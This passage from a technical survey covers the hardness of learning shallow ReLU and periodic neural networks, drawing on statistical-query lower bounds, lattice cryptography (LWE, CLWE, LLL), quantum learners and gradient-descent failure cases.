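If we flip the sign of one coordinate x_i with i in S, the unit with pattern w receives the weighted sum that previously went to the unit whose pattern differs from w only in the i-th sign. The flip therefore swaps the units in pairs. The two units in each pair have opposite output weights, so g_S(x) becomes −g_S(x).

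If T is a different set of k coordinates, some coordinate i belongs to S and not to T. Flipping x_i reverses the sign of g_S(x) and leaves g_T(x) alone, so it reverses the sign of their product. A Gaussian distribution stays the same under the flip. Therefore

E[g_S(x)g_T(x)] = −E[g_S(x)g_T(x)] = 0.

The argument works for any activation and any input distribution that is symmetric under sign flips, as long as g_S is not zero everywhere. It also works with an odd activation at the output. With ReLUs, g_S is zero everywhere for odd k above 1, and with sigmoids for even k, because opposite patterns then cancel. For suitable k, Goel and colleagues prove that the root mean square of g_S on Gaussian inputs is at least an inverse polynomial in m.

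Choosing 8 coordinates out of 100 gives about 1.9 × 10¹¹ orthogonal targets, each computed by 256 ReLUs. By Bessel's inequality, a typical target's squared correlation with any fixed function is smaller than the target's mean square by this factor. In general, a learner needs d^Ω(log m) queries, even with tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log m)). When m is polynomial in d, this tolerance is smaller than any inverse polynomial, so the bound covers every polynomial batch size.

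For real-valued labels, the bound covers only correlational statistical queries (CSQ), which can implement gradient descent on the squared loss for any network. Orthogonality alone can't extend the bound to general statistical queries (SQ), because there are about d^ℓ orthogonal Hermite polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables, and known SQ algorithms learn them with far fewer than d^ℓ queries.

Goel and colleagues prove a bound against all SQ algorithms by making the labels random. The label is 1 with probability (1 + f(x))/2 and −1 otherwise, where f is, for example, the tanh of the network's output. With ±1 labels, correlational queries are as powerful as any others, so the bound holds for every loss function a polynomial-time learner can compute. But the labels are noisy, so even someone who knows S can't predict them perfectly.

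Goel and colleagues trained networks of 640 tanh units on 6,000 examples from targets with 128 tanh units and 14 inputs. Training error was close to zero but test error stayed high, with both real-valued and ±1 labels. With real-valued labels, an exhaustive search would have found the target almost immediately, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 of the 14 coordinates.

### Hiding the network in a plane

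Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, independently found a construction whose bound grows much faster with the number of units. They place the weight vectors of 2k units at equal angles in a plane and give them alternating output weights of 1 and −1. For k = 4, the eight ReLUs compute

F(z₁, z₂) = |z₁| + |z₂| − |z₁ + z₂|/√2 − |z₁ − z₂|/√2.

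Rotating the plane by 45° exchanges the positive and negative units, so F changes sign. If we write F as a sum of waves in the angle around the origin, only waves that change sign under this rotation can appear, and these have 4, 12, 20 and so on cycles per turn. A polynomial of degree 3 or less contains only waves with at most 3 cycles per turn, so F is uncorrelated with all such polynomials on Gaussian inputs. For general k, the same argument covers every degree below k. The paper's lemma wrongly includes degree k as well. With ReLUs, k has to be even, because the units cancel completely when k is odd.

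The target in d dimensions is F applied to the projection of x onto a hidden plane. If the cosine of the smallest angle between two planes is c, their targets have a correlation of at most c^k, because F has no Hermite components below degree k. For two random planes, c is of order 1/√d, so with d = 10,000 and k = 4 the correlation is at most about 10⁻⁸. A set of planes that are all nearly perpendicular to one another in this sense can have a size exponential in a power of d.

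Reaching a small constant error therefore requires either a correlational query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. This bound is superpolynomial whenever the number of units grows with d. With 256 units, k is 128, compared with 8 in the parity-signed construction. Goel and colleagues note that combining this family with their random ±1 labels gives a correspondingly stronger bound against all SQ algorithms.

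For noise-free real-valued labels, though, a simple non-correlational query finds the hidden plane. F grows in proportion to the distance r from the origin within the plane, and |F| is never more than 0.414r. If we keep only the examples with |F| > 1, the projection of x onto the plane has a squared length of at least 5.8, compared with an average of 2 over all examples. The remaining inputs therefore vary more inside the plane than outside it, which principal component analysis can detect. We keep about 0.7% of examples. With d = 10,000, three million examples leave about 20,000, which is enough. The correlational bound suggests that about 10⁸ examples are necessary.

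Filtered PCA, an algorithm from 2020, uses this idea. Chen and colleagues list it as the best known algorithm for two-layer ReLU networks with arbitrary output weights. For m units without biases and input dimension d, it takes time m^poly(m/ε) · poly(d). This is polynomial in d when m and the error ε are fixed, but it grows too quickly with m to be practical for large networks. As of 2022, even achieving a running time of d^O(m) · poly(1/ε) was an open problem.

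### Why exact labels defeat general SQ bounds

*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2018) gave a reason to doubt that anyone could prove an SQ bound for noise-free, real-valued networks. It showed that a few statistical queries are enough to learn every class in which any two different targets agree with probability zero on a random input. Chen and colleagues describe this condition as seemingly innocuous, since two different smooth functions rarely take exactly the same value.

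A single example is enough to identify a target in such a class. If the targets are numbered in binary, the j-th query can find the target that gives x the label y and return the j-th digit of its number. The result is the same on every example, so its average is exactly 0 or 1, and an answer within any tolerance below ½ reveals the digit. For a class of 10¹¹ targets, 37 queries are enough. Each query may take a very long computation, but an SQ lower bound counts only queries.

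The trick can work even when the condition fails. In the two-coordinate ReLU example, |y| always equals √2|x_i| for one of the two coordinates i in S. A query that returns 1 if |y| = √2|x_i| and 0 otherwise has an average of ½ if i is in S and 0 if it isn't. So d easy queries, one for each coordinate, find S, even though two of these targets that share one coordinate agree on a sixth of all inputs.

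Such queries need labels of unlimited precision. Adding a little noise to the labels or requiring the queries to be Lipschitz prevents them from working, as in the theorem of Song and colleagues. Vempala and Wilmes use the same restrictions in their lower bound for learning polynomials of degree k on inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The learner needs d^Ω(k) queries if they are correlational or Lipschitz. The bound also holds for a learner that asks yes-or-no questions about individual examples whose labels have Gaussian noise.

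Gradient descent nearly matches this bound. Vempala and Wilmes fix random hidden weights and train only the output weights of a network with d^O(k) sigmoids or ReLUs. With sigmoids and an odd target, or ReLUs and an even one, the error comes close to that of the best polynomial of degree k. This result doesn't make small ReLU networks easy to learn, because approximating a ReLU's sharp corner takes a high-degree polynomial. On Gaussian inputs, approximating one ReLU with a squared error of 10⁻⁴ takes degree about 56. Goel and colleagues point out that the hard polynomials aren't small networks, because a superpolynomial bound requires targets with superpolynomially long descriptions.

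### Turning Boolean problems into Gaussian ones

Building networks whose labels are almost Boolean gets around the observation of Vempala and Wilmes. Daniely and Vardi had already developed a suitable method in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, although they aimed to prove hardness for all polynomial-time algorithms.

The hardness proof starts from a local pseudorandom generator with a secret seed of n bits. The generator computes each output bit by applying a fixed function P to the seed bits at r random positions, which are public. The proof assumes that for any constant s, there are a constant r and a function P for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish n^s output bits from random bits.

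To make this a learning problem, each input encodes the r positions as r blocks of n bits, with a single 0 in each block marking one position. The label is the corresponding output bit. A network with at most 2^r hidden ReLUs can compute it, with the seed stored in its weights. An algorithm that learned these networks would predict new output bits better than anyone can predict coin flips, so it would break the generator.

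The next step replaces the bits with Gaussian numbers. A coordinate counts as 0 if it is below a cutoff c and as 1 otherwise, where a standard Gaussian falls below c with probability 1/n (for n = 1,000, c is about −3.09). A block of n Gaussian coordinates then contains exactly one 0 with probability about 37%, and five blocks all do with probability about 0.7%, so enough Gaussian inputs are valid encodings. For each public set of positions, one can generate such an input by drawing each coordinate from the Gaussian restricted to the side of c that matches its bit.

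A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. Daniely and Vardi's network instead computes

max{0, N₁(z) − N₂(z) − N₃(z)}.

On valid encodings with no coordinate in a narrow band just above c, N₁ equals the generator's output bit. N₂ is large if the input isn't a valid encoding, and N₃ is large if some coordinate lies in the band. In both cases the network outputs zero. Only N₁ depends on the seed, so someone who has the output bit y but not the seed can compute the exact label of the Gaussian example. No label noise is necessary, and an efficient learner for these networks would break the generator.

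The theorem covers networks with d^ε hidden neurons for any constant ε > 0. Daniely and Vardi call these depth-3 networks, while Chen and colleagues count three hidden layers because the output unit also applies a ReLU. The same method shows that two-layer networks are hard to learn when the inputs are independent random bits that are mostly 1, which don't need to be rounded at a cutoff.

Chen and colleagues use one fewer layer and extend the method to statistical queries. They start from parity functions, and their network sums one term for each possible value of the count ⟨v, x⟩. A term is active only if the count has that value and no coordinate is too close to the cutoff of zero. To check all coordinates at once, they use a truncated inclusion–exclusion formula of quasi-polynomial size, which is somewhat more than polynomial. They then add unused input coordinates until the network's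 size is polynomial in the new dimension. This padding weakens the exponential bound for parities, but the bound remains superpolynomial.

Vempala and Wilmes's trick fails here because the label on a Gaussian example can be computed from the input and one parity bit. A query on the lifted problem is therefore equivalent to a query about parities and can't extract anything more from the label. Any two of these networks also agree on a substantial fraction of inputs, since two different parities agree half the time.

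The result holds for every SQ algorithm, with no restriction on its queries, even when the labels have no noise. To reach a squared error of 1/poly(d), the learner must make superpolynomially many queries or use a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The same lift proves hardness for all polynomial-time algorithms under the Learning with Rounding assumption. In Learning with Rounding, each label is a weighted sum modulo q, rounded to a coarser scale. Chen and colleagues obtain this hardness with a single hidden layer when the inputs are uniformly random bits instead of Gaussian.

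Filtered PCA also works for deeper bias-free networks, and its running time is polynomial in d for any fixed network size and error. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because the lifted networks have biases and their size grows polynomially with d. Chen and colleagues had no comparable theorem for networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs, so the known bounds for those networks still required correlational queries, Lipschitz queries or noisy labels.

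### Positive output weights

The cancellation behind these two-layer constructions is impossible if all output weights are positive. For ReLUs with unit weight vectors wᵢ and output weights aᵢ,

E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

In the eight-ReLU network F, the positive and negative terms of this sum cancel. When all the aᵢ are positive, each term adds a positive amount along its own direction, so every important weight vector affects the matrix.

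Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for m units without biases. To reach a root-mean-square error of ε, relative to the size of the noisy labels, it estimates the matrix from d · poly(m/ε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. It keeps the m leading eigenvectors and then searches a grid of networks whose weight vectors lie in the space they span. The search takes time (m/ε)^O(m²), which is polynomial in d only for m up to about √(log d). For three units and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, ignoring constants.

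Even so, this was the first polynomial-time guarantee for three or more ReLUs on Gaussian inputs without conditions on the weight vectors. Earlier algorithms required linearly independent weight vectors, and their running time depended on the condition number. The method uses only correlational queries, so the result also proves that networks with positive output weights and those with mixed signs differ in difficulty in the CSQ model.

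Later algorithms slowed the growth of running time with the number of units, m. One by Diakonikolas and Kane, cited by Chen and colleagues, takes time (m/ε)^(log² m) · poly(d/ε). Their later method, based on compressed tensors, is polynomial in d and m but takes time exponential in a power of 1/ε. Zheng's *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (October 2026) removed the exponential factor. Its algorithm learns m bias-free ReLUs with positive output weights in time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε, where ε is now the squared error and the output weights add up to at most 1. The weight vectors may be linearly dependent or arbitrarily close together.

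Zheng's algorithm also starts from Hermite moments, but at higher even degrees. As with sums of cosine units, dividing by the activation's coefficient gives the sum of the tensors aᵢwᵢ^(⊗2j). The ReLU's coefficient at degree 2j shrinks only like j^(−5/4), so dividing by it amplifies errors very little. High tensor powers also help separate directions. For example, if two unit vectors have inner product 0.9, their tensor powers have inner product 0.9^(2j), which is about 0.01 at degree 2j = 44. The resources needed to estimate a moment grow exponentially in j, but remain polynomial in the other quantities if j is only logarithmic in them.

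The algorithm uses these moments to find at most m approximate directions. Each direction is close to a true weight vector, and every weight vector with a substantial output weight has a direction close to it. The algorithm then reweights the Gaussian data to magnify the region around each direction, refines the estimates and fits the output weights by convex optimisation. It does not need to distinguish almost identical weight vectors, because the root-mean-square difference between two ReLUs is at most the distance between their weight vectors, so swapping one for the other barely changes the predictions. The final network has at most 2m units.

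The labels may contain noise that averages to zero for each input, and the resources required grow only linearly with the noise variance. For arbitrary labels, Zheng gives a weaker guarantee. The predictor's excess error can be larger than that of the best positive network by a factor of order m³ times logarithms, or about 1,000 for ten units before the logarithms. The exponents in the polynomial running time are unspecified constants, and the theorem doesn't cover biases.

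### Separated features and chosen inputs

Another condition is that no two weight vectors are too close together. On random examples, the correlational bounds still apply under this condition. In the plane construction, the lines containing the weight vectors are separated by an angle of π/k, which is only polynomially small in the number of units. The tensor methods need linearly independent weight vectors, and 2k vectors in a plane are far from independent.

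Separation is enough if the learner may choose its inputs. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers sums of the form

f(x) = σ₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + σ_m(⟨v_m, x⟩),

where every unit can have its own unknown activation. The activations must be Lipschitz, and the angle between any two of the lines along the vᵢ must be at least some γ₀. There may be many more units than input dimensions. Using slightly inaccurate values of f at chosen points, Liu's algorithm approximates f on any ball around the origin. It also recovers the direction of every unit whose activation isn't close to linear there. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in all the parameters, including 1/γ₀ and the radius of the ball.

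The method relies on the Fourier transform of f, which is concentrated along the lines through the origin in the directions vᵢ. The algorithm measures how much of the transform lies in a large region, discards the region if the amount is close to zero, and otherwise divides it further. Gaussian examples don't allow such a search, because almost every random input mixes contributions from all regions of the transform, so the learner can't measure one small region at a time.

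Chen and colleagues prove that if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient learner can reach a small constant error on ReLU networks of some constant depth. This holds even if the learner can request the label of any input it chooses.

The table compares the bounds with the best guarantees for the same or closely related classes. Here m is the number of hidden units, and the inputs are Gaussian unless otherwise noted.

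| Class | Learners the bound covers | Lower bound | Best known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of about s√d sigmoids or ReLUs | λ-Lipschitz queries as accurate as averages over about s²d examples | 2^Ω(d)/(λs²) queries (Song and colleagues) | Tensor methods for some networks with well-conditioned weights |
| Parity-signed sums with random ±1 labels | All SQ algorithms | d^Ω(log m) queries (Goel and colleagues) | Search over all d^O(log m) sets of coordinates |
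| One hidden layer of ReLUs, any output weights | Correlational queries | d^Ω(m) examples, by the usual conversion (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | m^poly(m/ε) · poly(d) without biases (as of 2022) |
| Polynomials of degree k on the sphere | Correlational, Lipschitz or noisy queries | d^Ω(k) queries (Vempala and Wilmes) | Gradient descent on output weights, d^O(k) |
| Two hidden layers of ReLUs | All SQ algorithms; all polynomial-time algorithms under Learning with Rounding | Superpolynomial (Chen and colleagues) | Polynomial in d for fixed size and error, without biases |
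| Three layers of ReLUs, including the output | All polynomial-time algorithms, if local pseudorandom generators exist | Superpolynomial (Daniely and Vardi) | Polynomial in d for fixed size and error, without biases |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, positive output weights, no biases | None | None | poly(d, m, 1/ε) (Zheng) |
| Separated features, with inputs chosen by the learner | None | None | Polynomial in all parameters (Liu) |

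## Can algorithms that do not rely on gradients learn periodic neurons?

Some can, if the labels are almost perfectly accurate. Gradients hardly depend on the direction of a fast cosine, but the examples themselves contain enough information to identify it. Song, Zadik and Bruna study how quickly an algorithm can extract that information when the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are

y = cos(2π⟨u, x⟩) + noise, with noise of size at most β.

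Here u = γv/2π, so its length ‖u‖ = γ/2π is the number of oscillations per unit distance along v. An adversary may choose the noise, and at β = 1 the adversary can make every label zero, so learning is impossible.

### Few examples, too many directions

A learner with unlimited time can search exhaustively over directions. It converts each label y into r = arccos(y)/2π, which, without noise, is the distance from ⟨u, x⟩ to the nearest whole number. It then lists unit vectors densely enough that one of them is very close to v, scores each by the share of examples in which it reproduces r to within a small margin, and returns the one with the highest score.

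Suppose d = 100, ‖u‖ = 20 and β = 0.0001. The noise can change r by up to 0.00225, and the algorithm allows a margin of three times that. A candidate within 0.000225 of v reproduces r in at least 68% of the examples, while a candidate that points elsewhere does so by chance in about 2.7%. With the published constants, about 54,000 examples are enough to distinguish the two kinds of candidate, but the list contains roughly 10³⁶⁵ candidates.

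In general, the search needs on the order of d log(γ/β) examples and time exponential in the same quantity. It needs few examples because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This guarantee holds in any dimension for β up to a small constant, about 0.00012 in the published version. So if every fast algorithm fails on such data, it must be because computing time is limited rather than because there are too few examples.

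### Learning with errors and its continuous version

The evidence that fast algorithms fail comes from a problem in cryptography called learning with errors (LWE), which is to find a secret vector s from slightly wrong values of ⟨s, x⟩ modulo q. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve it.

In 2021, Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a version for real numbers called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The input x is a standard Gaussian vector, and its label is

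z = ⟨u, x⟩ + e modulo 1,

where e is a small Gaussian error of scale α. The label gives the position within a period but not the number of complete periods. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with x. An algorithm counts as successful even if it beats guessing by only an inverse polynomial in d.

Bruna and colleagues connected this task to the approximate shortest vector problem (SVP), which asks for an approximation of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a given factor. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for CLWE would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for SVP on every lattice, with a factor of order d/α. The theorem requires ‖u‖ to be at least 2√d, which means γ ≥ 4π√d, and ‖u‖/α to be at most polynomial in d. For d = 100 and α = 0.0001, γ must be at least 126, and the factor is about a million,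 ignoring constants.

Nobody has shown that SVP is NP-hard for factors this large. The standard conjecture is that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm achieves any polynomial factor.

The frequency condition is consistent with the running time of a known algorithm. Diakonikolas and Kane's polynomial method learns a cosine of frequency γ in time 2^O(γ²), ignoring polynomial factors. This bound is 2^O(√d) when γ = d^(1/4) and grows to 2^O(d) when γ is of order √d.

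### From a learner to a lattice algorithm

Song, Zadik and Bruna show how to solve CLWE with any efficient learner for noisy cosines. Given a list of pairs (x, z), which may be CLWE samples or random ones, the procedure is as follows:

1. Replace each label z with cos(2πz).
2. Give some of the new pairs to the learner, which returns a predictor.
3. Measure the predictor's loss on the remaining pairs and compare it with the loss of the best constant.

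If the pairs are CLWE samples, taking the cosine removes the "modulo 1", because adding a whole number to z doesn't change cos(2πz), so the new label is cos(2π⟨u, x⟩ + 2πe). Since the slope of cos(2πt) is never more than 2π, this differs from cos(2π⟨u, x⟩) by at most 2π|e|. The learner thus receives a cosine neuron with slightly noisy labels, and its predictor beats the best constant by at least an inverse polynomial. If the original labels were random, the new ones are still independent of x, and no predictor can beat the best constant, so we can tell the two cases apart by measuring the predictor's loss.

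The noise bound β has to be larger than α by a factor that grows faster than √(log d), so that rare large errors don't exceed it. For example, with α = 0.0001 and a million samples, every error is almost certainly below 0.0006, so it changes the label by less than 0.004.

If the shortest vector problem (SVP) is hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn cosine neurons with γ ≥ 4π√d when the labels have polynomially small adversarial noise. This holds even if the learner may return any kind of predictor and only has to do slightly better than a constant one. The result also covers SGD on networks built to imitate other learners, which the statistical query (SQ) bounds do not. Klivans and Sherstov had already based hardness on lattice problems, but they used a contrived distribution of Boolean inputs, while the inputs here are Gaussian.

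The same steps work not only for the cosine but for any activation of period 1 with bounded slope, such as a triangular wave. The proof uses only the noise that a Gaussian error inside the activation produces, so the noise doesn't have to be adversarial.

The same difficulty applies to two-layer ReLU networks. Such a network can compute a piecewise linear function with about 4,400 corners that stays within 0.01 of cos(126t) for t between −5 and 5, and a Gaussian coordinate falls outside that range less than once in a million draws. An algorithm that learns these networks under a little adversarial noise would therefore also learn the cosine, because the approximation error can count as part of the noise. The theorem of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, needs no label noise but uses two hidden layers.

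### Recovering the direction from exact labels

The hardness disappears when the noise is extremely small. Song, Zadik and Bruna give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds u, up to its sign, from d + 1 examples, one more than linear regression would need if the labels were the weighted sums ⟨u, x⟩ themselves.

A noise-free label leaves two things unknown about ⟨u, x⟩: the nearest whole number K, and whether ⟨u, x⟩ lies above or below it. So each example gives an equation

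⟨u, xᵢ⟩ = Kᵢ + aᵢrᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 or −1.

If the learner knew every Kᵢ and aᵢ, it could find u by solving linear equations. To find them, it uses the fact that any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0, which is easy to compute. Multiplying the i-th equation by λᵢ and adding them all up eliminates u:

Σ aᵢλᵢrᵢ + Σ Kᵢλᵢ = 0.

The learner knows the 2d + 2 numbers λᵢrᵢ and λᵢ. The unknowns are the whole-number coefficients in a combination of these numbers that adds up to zero. Such a combination is called an integer relation.

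In one dimension, u is a single number. Suppose that the input 1.3 has label −0.729 and the input 0.7 has label 0.426. Inverting the cosine gives r₁ = 0.38 and r₂ = 0.18, so

1.3u = K₁ + 0.38a₁ and 0.7u = K₂ + 0.18a₂.

Multiplying the left equation by 0.7 and the right one by −1.3 and adding them gives

0.266a₁ − 0.234a₂ + 0.7K₁ − 1.3K₂ = 0.

The shortest nonzero integer solution is a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1, K₁ = 3 and K₂ = 2, which makes the sum 0.266 + 0.234 + 2.1 − 2.6 = 0. This gives 1.3u = 3.38, so u = 2.6. Reversing all four signs gives u = −2.6, which produces the same cosine.

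When there are many unknowns, the learner finds a short relation with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which quickly finds a fairly short vector in a lattice. Each choice of whole numbers gives one vector in the lattice, whose first entry is the resulting sum multiplied by a large constant and whose other entries are the whole numbers themselves. In the example, with 10,000 as the constant, the correct choice gives (0, 1, −1, 3, 2), which has length 3.9. Any choice whose sum isn't zero gives a vector of length at least 20.

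Wrong relations can also exist. In the example, u = 12.6 fits both labels exactly because the inputs have only one decimal place, but it requires the larger whole numbers 16 and 9. Most of the proof is spent showing that Gaussian inputs make such coincidences unlikely.

LLL may return a relation up to about 2^(d+1) times as long as the shortest one, so the labels must be precise enough to rule out false relations up to that length. There are roughly 2^(2d²) candidates, which suggests that the labels need about 2d² binary digits. At d = 100 that is 20,000 digits, compared with 53 in a double-precision number. The theorem requires even more precision. It allows noise of at most exp(−(d ln d)³), which at d = 100 means labels correct to about 42 million decimal places.

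The running time is polynomial but large. Song, Zadik and Bruna cite a bound of order d⁶ log³ M for LLL, where M is the length of the longest vector in the lattice's description. If log M is about d³, the bound is of order d¹⁵, or about 10³⁰ steps at d = 100.

These results divide the problem by the accuracy of the labels. The table assumes that γ is polynomial in d and at least 4π√d:

| Label noise β | What is known |
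|---|---|
| 1 or more | Learning is impossible |
| A small constant | About d log(γ/β) examples are enough for an exponential-time search |
| 1/poly(d) | No polynomial-time learner, if SVP is hard for quantum computers |
| exp(−d^c) with 0 < c < 1 | Open, but Song, Zadik and Bruna conjecture that it is hard |
| At most exp(−(d ln d)³) | LLL finds u from d + 1 examples in polynomial time |

The conjecture in the fourth row is based on an analogy with ordinary LWE, where the link to SVP holds even for errors this small. If the link also holds for CLWE at such errors, a learner could be used to approximate SVP to within a factor of about 2^(d^c), which no known polynomial-time algorithm can do for c < 1.

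### An obstacle for averages

Shamir's gradient bound holds even when the labels have no noise, yet LLL can learn periodic neurons from the same data. Without noise, the difficulty therefore comes from the gradient method, not the data. Similarly, gradient methods fail to learn parities from noise-free labels, but Gaussian elimination succeeds.

The 2024 bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues sharpens the contrast because it covers every SQ algorithm on fast cosines, not only gradient methods. An earlier general technique for proving such bounds required the distribution of x, given the label, to have a finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. This distance is infinite when a distribution puts positive probability on single points. Given an exact cosine label, ⟨v, x⟩ can take only a discrete set of values, so the earlier technique gave no useful bound.

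The new proof needs only the low-degree averages to match those of a Gaussian. It shows that for any bounded query, almost every direction v gives nearly the same answer as pure Gaussian data would. The oracle can therefore return the Gaussian answer, just as the oracle in Shamir's proof returns the average gradient.

Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that two other restricted families, sum-of-squares algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests, share this weakness. Researchers often treat the failure of these families as evidence that a problem is hard for every fast algorithm. Exact periodic data are a counterexample, so such evidence is more convincing when the problem includes noise.

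LLL can also solve phase retrieval, where the label is |⟨u, x⟩| and only the sign is missing. Taking the cosine of these labels gives noise-free cosine examples, so d + 1 examples are again enough. Approximate message passing, a standard method that many researchers had thought optimal among fast algorithms, needs about 1.128d. A 2017 paper had already reached d + 1 with a similar use of LLL.

### Quantum learners

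Quantum computers are good at finding periods. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, use this to learn periodic neurons with d quantum queries, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of cosines in the activation. The activation is a sum of a constant number of cosines with unknown coefficients, and the components of u must be positive and not too close to zero.

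The learner has access to a quantum example state, a superposition of all inputs, each paired with its label. Measuring the state would give one ordinary random example. In the quantum statistical query model, the learner instead specifies a measurement and receives its average result to within a tolerance. Here, the tolerance only has to be inversely polynomial.

The target repeats every 1/u_j units along coordinate j. The algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform, which concentrates the state on frequencies related to this period, and measures two of them. The continued fraction of their ratio gives a short list of guesses for the period. To test a guess, the algorithm measures how closely the target matches a copy of itself shifted by that amount. After finding every u_j this way, it fits the coefficients of the activation with ordinary gradient descent. The quantum measurement is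 informative because of the concentration on a few frequencies, which is also why gradients are uninformative.

The guarantee covers uniform, Gaussian, generalised Gaussian and logistic inputs, but the non-uniform distributions must be very wide. The state represents only a bounded region of inputs. For a Gaussian, each coordinate's density may vary by at most about 10% across that region, though the joint density can still fall exponentially with d towards the corners.

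Lewis and colleagues adapt Shamir's theorem to their restricted targets and show that, with Gaussian inputs, classical gradient methods need a number of gradients exponential in min{d, ‖u‖²}. They also prove that correlational statistical query (SQ) algorithms need 2^Ω(d) queries when the Gaussian is wide enough. They expect the hardness to extend to all SQ algorithms and all efficient classical algorithms, but leave this open because the existing proofs cover different parameters.

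An exponential quantum advantage over gradient methods is a weaker result than one over all classical algorithms, since LLL is a classical algorithm that learns a cosine from exact labels without gradients. LLL probably wouldn't work on this data, though, because the quantum state stores labels rounded to a polynomially fine grid, and the rounding errors are far too large for LLL.

The quantum algorithm also needs a different kind of access to the function, because its advantage depends on having a superposition of examples. The lattice result still applies to a quantum computer with only ordinary noisy examples, since an efficient quantum learner would give an efficient quantum algorithm for SVP, just as a classical one would. Lewis and colleagues note that building the superposition from classical examples is likely to take resources exponential in d. They suggest using the method when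 someone already has a complicated description of the function, such as a trained neural network, and wants a simpler one.

### Lattice assumptions in late 2026

The hardness result for noisy cosines depends on the assumption about SVP. Researchers have twice announced polynomial-time quantum algorithms that would have threatened that assumption. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the main claim of an April 2024 paper on LWE was withdrawn that month, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, who devised one of the earliest quantum algorithms, posted a draft on the dihedral coset problem, which known reductions connect to LWE. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), several of the draft's central proofs were only sketches.

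A result from the AI company Anthropic has had more effect. On 30 November 2026, it released a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, for module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. If the number of components, called the rank, is fixed, the algorithm takes time n^O(log n) for structures of degree n, which is not far above polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured versions of LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He later added, in an update quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve that.

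Encryption in use today is not in immediate danger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup appears only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking the smallest standard parameters would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic had briefed some of the group's members two weeks earlier.

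For periodic neurons, the distinction between structured and unstructured lattices matters because the proof for CLWE starts from SVP on arbitrary lattices. Its assumption holds as long as some lattices remain hard, so fast algorithms for module lattices alone don't contradict it. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. This is evidence about particular cryptosystems rather than a proof about every lattice. The title of Anthropic's paper also mentions integral lattices, in which all inner products are whole numbers.

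This proof turns a learner, even a classical one, into a quantum algorithm for SVP. If a quantum computer could solve SVP on all lattices, the proof would no longer give any reason to think that noisy cosines are hard to learn, even classically. The bounds for gradient methods and SQ algorithms would still hold, since they assume nothing about lattices.

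## Which conditions on the activation guarantee that a neuron can be learned?

Because periodic neurons can be hard, Yehudai and Shamir require the activation to be non-decreasing. For gradient descent, this condition isn't enough without further assumptions about the inputs. They study the loss

F(w) = ½E[(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨v, x⟩))²],

where the target vector v has length 1 and the labels are exact. The learner trains a neuron with the same activation as the target by gradient descent, SGD or gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps.

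### A single ReLU can fail on d inputs

For any distribution of independent starting weights, there is an input distribution inside the unit ball on which training a single ReLU almost always fails (Theorem 3.1).

The distribution is uniform over d inputs b₁e₁, …, b_d e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each bᵢ is whichever of 1 or −1 makes the starting neuron output zero on bᵢeᵢ with probability at least one half. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, either sign works. The target has vᵢ = bᵢ/√d, so every label equals 1/√d.

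If the starting weight wᵢ has the wrong sign, the ReLU is flat at input i, so this input contributes nothing to the gradient. No other input involves wᵢ, so wᵢ never changes. With high probability, at least d/4 of the weights are stuck this way. Each adds 1/(2d²) to the loss, so the loss stays at or above 1/(8d), although the target has a loss of zero.

This excess looks small only because the labels are small. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1/(2d), which is only four times the excess, and always predicting 1/√d would give zero loss.

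The paper gives the probability of failure as at least 1 − exp(−d/4), but Hoeffding's inequality, which its proof uses, yields 1 − exp(−d/8). With the corrected bound, the chance of avoiding failure at d = 100 is still less than 1 in 250,000. Replacing each input with a narrow distribution around it doesn't prevent the failure, so the discreteness of the original distribution isn't the cause.

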